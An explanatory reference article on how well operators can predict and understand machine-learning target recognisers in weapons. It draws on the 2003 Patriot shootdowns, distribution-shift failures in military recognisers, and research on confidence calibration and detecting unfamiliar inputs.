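# Operator understanding and predictability of machine-learning weapons

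## Predictability, reliability and understandability

A machine-learning weapon finds, classifies or follows targets using a learned model, which is software that engineers fitted to example data instead of writing out as rules. A target recogniser is a learned model that picks out possible targets in images, radar returns or other sensor data.

Weapons that select targets without a person choosing each one are older than machine learning. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross's report on a 2018 expert meeting, describes air-defence systems that fire when an incoming object's speed and trajectory meet set criteria. At that time, weapons with autonomous targeting generally ran on simple rules like these. Learned models have since reached the battlefield. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research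 and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) cites the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target. It reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine.

The ICRC argues that commanders will struggle to meet their legal duties in an attack if they cannot foresee what a weapon will do once they activate it. If the weapon contains a machine-learning model, whether anyone can foresee this depends partly on how engineers build the model.

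### How a target recogniser is made

Engineers start by collecting thousands of images from drone cameras or similar sensors, and people label each one "tank" or "no tank". A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel in colour, so each training example is a list of numbers paired with a label.

The engineers then choose a type of mathematical function to connect the numbers to the labels. For images this is nearly always a deep neural network, made of many layers of simple calculations. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine what each layer computes. A training algorithm runs the images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this until the fit is good enough, though the ICRC says developers find it hard to tell when it is.

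The engineers then test the finished network on labelled images they have kept back, and count how many it gets right. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, stress that no theory gives this figure in advance. Developers measure it by experiment, then apply it to new images on the assumption that these will resemble the old ones.

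Finally, the engineers freeze the parameters and copy the model onto the weapon's computer. The model gives each camera frame a score. Hand-written code compares the score with a threshold and, depending on the design, draws a box on an operator's screen or steers the weapon. People choose the threshold. Lowering it means the system misses fewer tanks but mistakes more buses for tanks. After installation, the model normally stays unchanged until somebody loads a new version. Some algorithms keep learning in use, which the ICRC regards as a further source of unpredictability, but Stadelmann and colleagues know of no deployed system that works this way.

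The same paper illustrates fitting with eleven points from the parabola y = x², some of them slightly off because of measurement error. A curve fitted through these points nearly matches the parabola where they lie close together, but drifts away from it across a gap. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly there. The curve still gives a y for every x, with no indication of which values are guesses. A target recogniser has the same weakness in a space with millions of dimensions, where nobody can plot the gaps.

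This is also why nobody can read the recogniser's rules from it afterwards. In the air-defence software, an engineer can find the line that compares an object's speed with a limit and say what raising the limit would do. A trained network instead has a very large number of parameters, all of which take part in the calculation, and in general no single one represents a gun barrel or a caterpillar track. Even the developers, who have access to every parameter, face this difficulty. Some other kinds of learned model store what they have learned in a structure that a person can query. Researchers have also built methods that try to show what influenced a network's output, but the results remain in dispute.

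The ICRC notes that even rule-based systems become unpredictable in their effects when the code is complex and the surroundings vary. A learned model adds uncertainty about its internal process to this uncertainty about the environment.

### Three properties that come apart

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) in September 2020, during a Geneva session of the international talks on autonomous weapons. The study examines the terms governments use to discuss the predictability and understandability of these weapons. It starts from the common demand that AI should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. These are separate requirements, and a weapon can meet one but not the other.

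Predictability is how well a given person can say beforehand what a system will do in a given situation. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, summarises a study by Holland Michel that distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it behaves in use as it did in testing or as its training data would suggest, and operationally predictable if the people using it can anticipate its actions. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, add that predictability covers both correct and incorrect outcomes, so a failure that everybody expected is a predictable outcome.

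Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp why a system does what it does. Holland Michel prefers the word to "explainability" because it covers the person's capacity as well as the machine's design, and because it does not suggest that the machine does the explaining. The same recognition system can therefore be fairly understandable to the engineer who built it but opaque to the soldier who launches the weapon.

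Reliability is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions. The ICRC treats it as a measure of how often a system fails, and as narrower than predictability.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper on language models that carry out tasks in several steps, divides these concepts differently, making predictability one of four dimensions of reliability. It also treats predictability as a property of the machine, judged by whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right (calibration) and whether it hands over to a person when it is likely to fail. Both are worth having, but a well-calibrated score on a screen is of little use to a commander who must decide the day before whether to launch. The UNIDIR sense is more useful to commanders because it concerns what a person can know in advance.

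The anti-personnel landmine, which has no software, is the ICRC's best example of how a weapon can have some of these properties without the others. It can be highly reliable, going off every time enough weight presses on it, and it is easy to understand, but nobody can say who will step on it or when. The ICRC defines predictability in the narrow sense as knowledge of a weapon's process, and in the broad sense as knowledge of the outcome. The landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense, as is a loitering weapon that homes in on radars. Such a weapon may attack only the one type of signal in its library, every time, but the person who launched it does not know which radar it will hit, where, or whether civilians live nearby.

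Other combinations of these properties are also possible. If a technician mistakenly sets a recogniser's threshold to zero, it labels every vehicle a tank, so it is unreliable but perfectly predictable, and anyone who has looked at the settings can understand it. A recogniser that testers have tried thousands of times on one desert range may be reliable and predictable there even though no one can explain how it works.

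### Two recognisers with the same score

Two hypothetical image recognisers each classify 950 of the same 1,000 images correctly. Sixty of the images show snow. The first recogniser makes all 50 of its errors on those 60 images, while the second makes errors at about the same rate whether or not an image shows snow.

| | Errors in 60 snow images | Errors in 940 other images | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
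| Snow-blind recogniser | 50 (83%) | 0 | 50 (5%) |
| Scattered-error recogniser | 3 (5%) | 47 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

The two recognisers are equally reliable over the whole test. A commander who has seen the table can keep the snow-blind recogniser on the ground when it snows to avoid every kind of error the test found. It made no errors in the 940 images without snow, though by the usual statistical rule of thumb its true error rate in such conditions could still be about 0.3 per cent. The scattered-error recogniser gets about one answer in twenty wrong whatever the weather, so the commander cannot avoid its errors in the same way.

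*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* goes further and argues that foreseeable failures are better than surprising ones, even when the surprising ones happen less often. That is too strong as a general rule, because predictable errors are preferable only for someone who can avoid them. In an Arctic winter, the recogniser that fails in snow is useless even to an operator who knows about the fault beforehand.

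Nobody understands either machine. The table shows that the snow-blind recogniser fails in snow, but not why. The cause may be white ground, or all 60 snow images may have come from one camera with an odd lens or from days with a low sun. If the cause is white ground, the recogniser may also fail on a salt flat in midsummer, but if it is the camera, the recogniser may do well in snow with a different one. The test results are identical in all these cases, so a commander who has learned only to avoid snow is relying on a pattern that may not hold outside the test set. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the general hazard brittleness, meaning that performance can drop quickly outside the conditions of the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant. One of their examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

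Errors that look scattered may also follow a pattern that the testers did not record. If nobody had noted which images showed snow, the errors of the recogniser that fails in snow would have looked random too, and the commander would have had no reason to choose between two machines with the same score. Some of a learned model's predictability therefore depends on how its test data are recorded.

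### A rate and a single engagement

If a force uses the scattered-error recogniser 1,000 times in conditions like those of the test, its planners can expect about 50 errors, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. A crew that uses it once, on one vehicle at one crossroads, knows only that the answer has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. The same error rate gives a good prediction of the total number of errors over many uses, but not of whether a particular answer will be wrong.

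Stadelmann and colleagues write that a model good enough to adopt probably works very well on typical inputs but may still be wrong in any given case. The ICRC asks what it would mean for a self-driving car's software to label an object "94% pedestrian", and whether 99.9 per cent would be enough, given that the figure is itself an estimate.

A small error rate per image can also produce a high error rate per item. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a factory inspection model that is right on 95 per cent of images. Each item needs up to 30 images, and with 30 the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. For example, two recognisers might each examine 30 vehicles per drone flight and average 1.5 errors per flight, with 6 flights in 100 taking place in snow. The first, whose errors are scattered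 at random, makes at least one mistake on 78 or 79 flights in 100. The second, which made all its test errors in snow, makes about 25 mistakes on each of the 6 snow flights and, if the test is a fair guide, none on the other 94.

An error count does not measure how serious the errors are. A recogniser that mistakes a rock for a tank wastes a munition, but mistaking a bus for a tank may kill the passengers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that average accuracy misses much of what matters in operation, such as severe failures that nobody detects or the time people spend confirming the machine's outputs. Two recognisers with 50 errors each could differ greatly on those measures.

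Holland Michel returned to the question of how much anyone can foresee in a later study of data problems in autonomous systems. In UNIDIR's announcement of that study, he calls the failure modes of such systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Stadelmann and colleagues hold that people who know how the models work should expect errors that look nonsensical to humans. The two views differ less than they appear to. Someone who knows the method can expect errors, and more of them where training data were thin, but Holland Michel's pessimism seems right about predicting which image will produce the next error.

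Limiting how a weapon is used can partly compensate for a model that is hard to understand. The ICRC recommends limits on a weapon's task, its environment, the area it may search and how long it may operate. Restricting a recogniser to ten minutes over open water does not make it easier to understand, but it greatly reduces the number of things the weapon can hit.

### Who needs to know what

A system is predictable or understandable to particular people, so it matters who has the knowledge. Developers need the most detail: which images were used in training, how people labelled them, and why a particular error occurs. Without that, they cannot tell whether a change will fix the error. Testers need error counts for each condition and a list of the conditions they never tried. That list will always be incomplete. As the ICRC points out, testers cannot try every possible input or work out what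 share of the possible outputs they have covered.

Before a state uses a weapon, a legal reviewer has to judge whether its forces could use it lawfully in the conditions they plan for. To do so, the reviewer needs to know not only the test scores but also what the weapon does after a false detection and whether anyone can stop it. The commander chooses the place, time and kind of target, so they need to know in which conditions errors are most common and which harmless objects in the area the recogniser tends to mislabel.

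An operator may have only seconds to intervene. The ICRC says that effective intervention requires continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working means of taking over or switching the weapon off. Marijan cites a distinction from the US National Academies between display transparency and explainability. Display transparency gives a person a real-time view of what a system is doing, which an operator needs during an engagement. Explainability gives an account afterwards of why the system did it, which an investigator needs.

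Writers disagree about whether commanders need to understand the model at all. According to Marijan, Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that they do not. Wood says explanations help the engineers who design and repair a system, but a commander who knows when it will and will not work, and acts accordingly, can use it ethically and legally. He also fears that people would trust an explainable system too much. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, likewise focuses less on the model than on how well it fits into a team of people and machines. By contrast, Article 36, an advocacy group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, argues that users who do not understand a system sufficiently also lose the ability to predict what it will do. Marijan adds that establishing whether a suspected war crime resulted from a malfunction or a person's bad decision requires some degree of explanation.

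Wood is right about the desert range, where the test record covers the conditions of use and a commander can rely on it without a theory of how the model works. Outside those conditions, the commander can rely only on an idea of why the model succeeds and fails, and even the developers of a deep neural network have a weak idea of this. Weapons tend to face untested conditions in war because the enemy has every reason to create them.

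A writer in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, asks whether the operator, the commander or the developer is responsible when a model's unexplained judgement turns out to be wrong. Responsibility is easier to trace for the snow-blind recogniser. A commander who read the test table and launched in a blizzard bears blame for a foreseeable failure, but if a supplier or tester withheld the table, the blame shifts towards them. Responsibility is harder to assign for the scattered-error recogniser, because the weapon may strike a bus even when everyone did their job and knew the 5 per cent error rate. It is unclear whether accepting that rate beforehand makes the commander answerable for the bus and, if not, who is.

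## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software used written rules to classify radar tracks and contained no learned model. The shootdowns are therefore a test of whether rules that an engineer can read are enough to keep a weapon from surprising its operators.

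A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control cabin on a truck, where two soldiers watch radar screens. The software marks each object with a symbol for what it appears to be, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Engineers originally designed the system to shoot down aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving it against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

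The US Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. But batteries could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

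### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. A Patriot radar was tracking the aircraft as the pilot began the descent.

The software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, a device on friendly aircraft that answers a coded radio signal. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the software's other inputs. The programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The screen showed the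 Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

The Patriot crew sent an IFF signal and got no answer. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's transponder before the flight, but the board concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not show up in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for flying home without IFF. Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The board thought the missing code made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered either signal.

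The crew had few other ways to check because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before.

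The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants a legal minimum decision time for such weapons, puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. That figure is hard to reconcile with FlightGlobal's report that the crew hit the aircraft from 25 kilometres away. The missile would have had to average more than 2.5 kilometres a second, even if the crew had fired at the moment of detection.

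The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

ARI, citing *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), reports that after this accident the Army told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that no missile could launch without deliberate human action. John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who has also analysed how the Army trains Patriot crews.

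On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, drawing on US Central Command's summary of its own inquiry. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, where staff also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected the same aircraft, made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. The matching reports made the crews and command staff more confident than they should have been, because two batteries of the same type, tracking the same aircraft, can easily make the same error.

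*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives a closer account. Riggs had travelled with the battalion as a television reporter and later spoke to unnamed Army sources. The screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. An officer in the command centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers up to operating status, and two missiles launched automatically. Hawley's account agrees. He writes that the tactical director meant the order as preparation, and either did not know or had forgotten that it would set off an engagement.

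The Washington Post, by contrast, reports that the command centre ordered the launch. An official summary might use that wording even if the officers gave an order that led to a launch without meaning to fire. If the wording is literal, they meant to fire and were mistaken only about the target. Hawley and Riggs's version is more likely because both describe the same unusual mechanism, though Riggs's sources were anonymous. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details.

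The crew could have checked the target by pressing a tab to see data showing whether it was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. According to Riggs, the missiles launched before anyone could look. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also showed the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. That crew had orders to launch too, but they were farther back, so they had time to examine the flight data and held their fire.

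### Automation surprise and mode confusion

Researchers who studied airline cockpits had already described this kind of failure. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) uses that term for situations in which an automated system does something its crew did not expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on surveys, incident reports, flight simulators, and conversations with pilots and instructors. Pilots describing incidents kept asking what the automation was doing, why it had done something, what it would do next and how they had got into a particular mode.

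An automation surprise begins when the automation is set up differently from how the crew thinks it is. A pilot may have made an entry that suits a different mode, or the system may have changed mode by itself in response to earlier inputs and sensor readings. Woods and Sarter found that crews seldom spotted the mismatch on their displays. They usually noticed it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

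The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode a system is in, and so about what it will do next. If Hawley is right, it explains the launch against the F/A-18. The director knew that the launchers were on standby but apparently missed that only standby was preventing a launch. Once the launchers were ready, the system would fire automatically, whereas in a manual mode it would have waited for an order. The Army had introduced standby to give people more control, but it also added another setting whose effects they had to remember under pressure.

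The Tornado shootdown fits the cockpit research less exactly, because the Patriot crew themselves decided to fire. They could see from the missile symbol on the screen what the system was doing, but they could not tell why. To understand why, they would have needed to know how broad the classification criteria were and that a missing IFF reply was one of them. A crew who saw the symbol, sent an IFF signal and got no answer might think they had two independent signs of a missile, when the missing reply had already helped to produce the symbol. The Patriot crew also could not foresee that the software would probably change its classification if they waited.

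In the F/A-18 case, the director could not say what the system would do next, and the crew had no time to find out why it showed a missile. Riggs describes their euphoria when the screen showed that they had destroyed the target. They discovered the error only from its effects, when it was too late to correct, whereas a pilot who flies through the intended altitude can often recover.

### What the inquiries found

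The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. They included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, the battery's isolation, and flight routes that planners had drawn without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The board thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

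Patriot belonged to the US Army, so most of the recommendations the Ministry of Defence published concerned British equipment and procedures. The board asked for closer coordination of airspace and research into the Tornado's IFF failures. It also asked that US investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

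The Defense Science Board examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and fired on it, killing no one. Government Executive reported that the battery's crew had left it on automatic while they took cover, and that its radar had identified the F-16 as hostile.

The Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships shared too little information, which could leave a battery operating almost alone. The Patriot system operated largely automatically and training taught crews to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board wanted a fix for IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control,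 supported by changes to software, displays and training.

With nine ballistic missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, even a very accurate classifier can mislead its users. If it mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would produce about nine false alarms, as many as the real missiles. A missile symbol would then be right only half the time. Riggs wrote that there were hundreds of false missile tracks, some from friendly aircraft and others from nothing. If so, most of the ballistic missiles on the crews' screens did not exist, and training crews to trust the software was a mistake.

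Before the war, a battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks, but the Army did not warn the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. According to Riggs, a trainer from Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, could not reproduce the false tracks for crews to practise on. The day after the F/A-18 shootdown, the battery that had fired saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire.

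Central Command disciplined nobody for either shootdown. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had not been negligent and had followed the rules of engagement. The British findings mostly concern decisions by people outside the control cabin, including those who set the criteria, wrote the rules and designed the training.

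### From written rules to a learned classifier

ARI describes Patriot's software as deterministic if-then code. The British board could therefore identify the software's criteria, see that the Tornado's descent had met them, and recommend narrower ones. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that engineers had changed the software to better identify and classify airborne objects.

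Investigators need a record of the inputs as well as readable code. The British inquiry took 12 months, and the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay partly to difficulty obtaining compatible US technical data. In the F/A-18 case, Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Central Command's public summary did not explain why the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified and may contain a better explanation, but the public evidence that investigators can trace a shootdown to its cause comes mainly from the Tornado case.

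The crews benefited less from the readable rules than the investigators did. Before the war, an engineer could have warned the crews that the software might label a friendly aircraft an anti-radiation missile if it descended towards the battery with a failed transponder. The warning would have followed from the criteria, and a soldier could have used it without reading any code. Crews whose training paid little attention to false alarms apparently never received it.

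If Patriot had used a learned classifier, even the engineer would have struggled to give that warning. Testers might have found the problem by trying thousands of recorded descents, but only if they had thought to include aircraft with failed transponders. After an accident, investigators with the recorded radar data could rerun the model and reproduce the error, but they would not find a limit that someone had set too wide. To correct the error, engineers would have to retrain the model and check what else had changed.

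A learned classifier might still make fewer mistakes. It could detect differences between a Tornado and a missile that the written criteria left out, and with 41,000 sorties even a small improvement could save lives. But *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. The officers who ignored 15 missile symbols had seen weeks of false tracks, whereas a crew whose classifier failed once a year would have little reason to doubt it when it was wrong.

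Better classification would not solve the mode problem either. Hand-written code would probably still control whether a launcher fires when it becomes ready, and a director could still forget what that code does.

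## Target recognition outside its training conditions

A learned classifier can mislead its users much as Patriot's missile symbol did, and it can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

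The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, and Simpson did not separate their effects, so his account does not show that the angle caused the poor result. He gave only round figures. Military Times later wrote that the recogniser scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test, not combat use.

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The programme also produced Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines many intelligence feeds, but CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* treats target recognition as a separate line of work. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) relays Bloomberg's wartime figures for recognition. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and only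 30 per cent in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow and no false-alarm rate for either soldiers or Maven.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on Maven, told The Wire China that recognisers that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise tanks, or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. The Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and contractors retrained the models. Detection scores had dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent and began to recover, though Manson stressed that this took time. She also said the team struggled to test accuracy partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so it is unclear how anyone arrived at the 84 per cent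 figure.

### Distribution shift

Both failures are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. This resembles using the earlier curve, fitted to eleven points, to estimate values in the gap between the points.

The Air Force program and the first Maven models are old for machine-learning systems, so their scores do not show how well a current recogniser would perform. The closest public test is Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), which used synthetic aperture radar images. A moving radar builds these from echoes, by day or night and through cloud. The images cover 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained a modern image network on the two simplest scenes and tested it on a factory, an urban area and woodland. He also trained one version with the vehicle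 blacked out of the images and another with everything else blacked out.

| What the network could see | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Guessing would identify the right vehicle type 2.5 per cent of the time. A network given only the backgrounds did so three times out of four in the training scenes, so the ground around each vehicle must have differed in ways that revealed its type. Those clues were misleading in new scenes, where removing the background raised accuracy by eight points, to 30.8 per cent. That is still very poor, so the background explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

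Test results for the hypothetical snow-blind recogniser could not show whether white ground or an unusual camera had caused its errors. This kind of control, in which testers hide parts of the image and retrain the recogniser, can partly answer that question by showing whether the ground alone is enough to produce a high score.

Shaya also varied the radar's downward angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) attributes this sensitivity to the way even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. A change of angle alone could therefore produce a fall as large as the one Simpson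 described, at least on radar, but Defense One does not say which sensors the Air Force used.

More radar data did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than the first network and scored 16.8 per cent in the new scenes. The image collection's creators had ranked the two networks the other way round, so their order means little, but both did badly in both studies. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the creators' paper, reports that they found no good method for dealing with changes of scene and angle.

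These results are only a rough guide to how a weapon would perform. Every image contained one vehicle, and the network only had to choose among 40 labels; it did not have to search empty ground for a target. Military developers may also have far more data on the vehicles they care about. Some shifts also do less damage. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks to classify scenes in one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. Accuracy fell by 5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 74 for Shaya's change of scene. A commander who knows only that conditions have changed cannot tell how far accuracy will fall.

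Infrared cameras work in the dark but have the same problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports substantial shifts within and between collections of infrared drone images. Training on artificial images can recover some of the lost performance. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) generated labelled aerial images that resembled a new region. Detectors trained with these images scored 4 to 23 per cent higher on a standard detection measure than detectors trained only on images from the original region. The method still requires some images from the new region, so it helps a force that knows in advance where it will operate.

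### Confidence scores under changed conditions

If a recogniser's confidence fell whenever its accuracy did, operators could protect themselves by ignoring low-confidence detections. Whether it does depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence scores match its accuracy. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the usual example that about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. To measure calibration, testers group predictions by score, compare each group's average score with the share that were correct, and average the gaps. By Simpson's figures, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the Air Force program was 65 percentage points.

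A well-calibrated recogniser can still be useless. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can achieve good calibration by giving every input the same average score. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, a program that gives each vehicle a 5 per cent chance of being a tank is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the tanks from the other vehicles.

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, both clear and degraded by effects such as simulated cloud. On two collections of colour photographs, models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average calibration gap of 2.3 points in clear conditions and 44 points under heavy cloud. For models pretrained on ordinary photographs, the gaps were 2.4 and 25 points. A buyer who compared the two groups only on clear images would have seen almost no difference in calibration.

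The usual repairs did not work well either. Rescaling all of a model's scores by a single number, chosen on familiar images, could not offset the effect of the added cloud, and neither could averaging several models. A third method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Even a successful repair to the scores would leave the recognition errors in place. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study of street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

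These findings cast doubt on a common safeguard, in which the software passes on only detections above a chosen confidence score and leaves the rest to a person. At the heaviest cloud setting in Lehmann and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, yet nearly all the predictions still passed the filter, so an operator who trusted it would have received almost every error.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

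A separate program, called a detector, can try to recognise when an image is unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) examines two common designs. The first uses the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final scores. Training images of the same class produce similar lists, which form a cluster. The detector measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest cluster and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit.

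Detecting unfamiliar objects by their distance from the training data fails when training has not required the network to represent the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, because the training task had not required it to separate the two. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the distance detector ranked the unfamiliar one as stranger only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

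The other design uses the network's confidence scores and treats a low score as a sign of an unfamiliar image. But uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether any label fits. A half-hidden tank might get a low score even though the training set contained many like it, while a construction crane might get a high one because it shares the feature that best separated tanks from buses in training. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more training data do not remove this mismatch, since a classifier trained only on familiar classes has no way to learn which features would reveal an unfamiliar one.

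Almansour and Tonguz tested six detectors of these and related kinds on aerial photographs from an unfamiliar collection. The detectors ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one 71 to 77 per cent of the time. At a threshold that correctly classified 95 per cent of one group, they misclassified 83 to 88 per cent of the other. An alarm based on such a detector would either sound almost constantly or miss most unfamiliar images.

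Statistical tests on batches of images did better. They check whether a group of 16, 32 or 64 recent images differs from a reference set. In the main experiment, one test reliably detected the change with 16 images, while others needed more. A reconnaissance drone could use such a test to warn that images from a whole district differ from the reference set. A weapon closing on one vehicle may not have time to collect a batch, and the result would not show whether that vehicle caused the difference.

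A recogniser can also classify an unfamiliar image correctly. The weakest network in the same study classified 84 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs correctly, so a perfect alarm for unfamiliar images would have blocked about five correct answers for each error. Crews who saw this would have a reason to turn the alarm off.

Some changes are easier to detect because the weapon already measures them. Shaya proposes that software compare the radar's angle with the angles in the training images for each type of vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. One of his experiments shows why each type needs its own comparison. The network had been trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but had seen another ten types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 69 per cent of the test images of the 30 types but only 9 per cent of those of the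 other ten, and it labelled nine in ten images of those ten as one of the 30. The average accuracy across all the types at that angle would not have shown this difference. Shaya calls these errors confident, but his results report only which labels the network chose, not its confidence scores.

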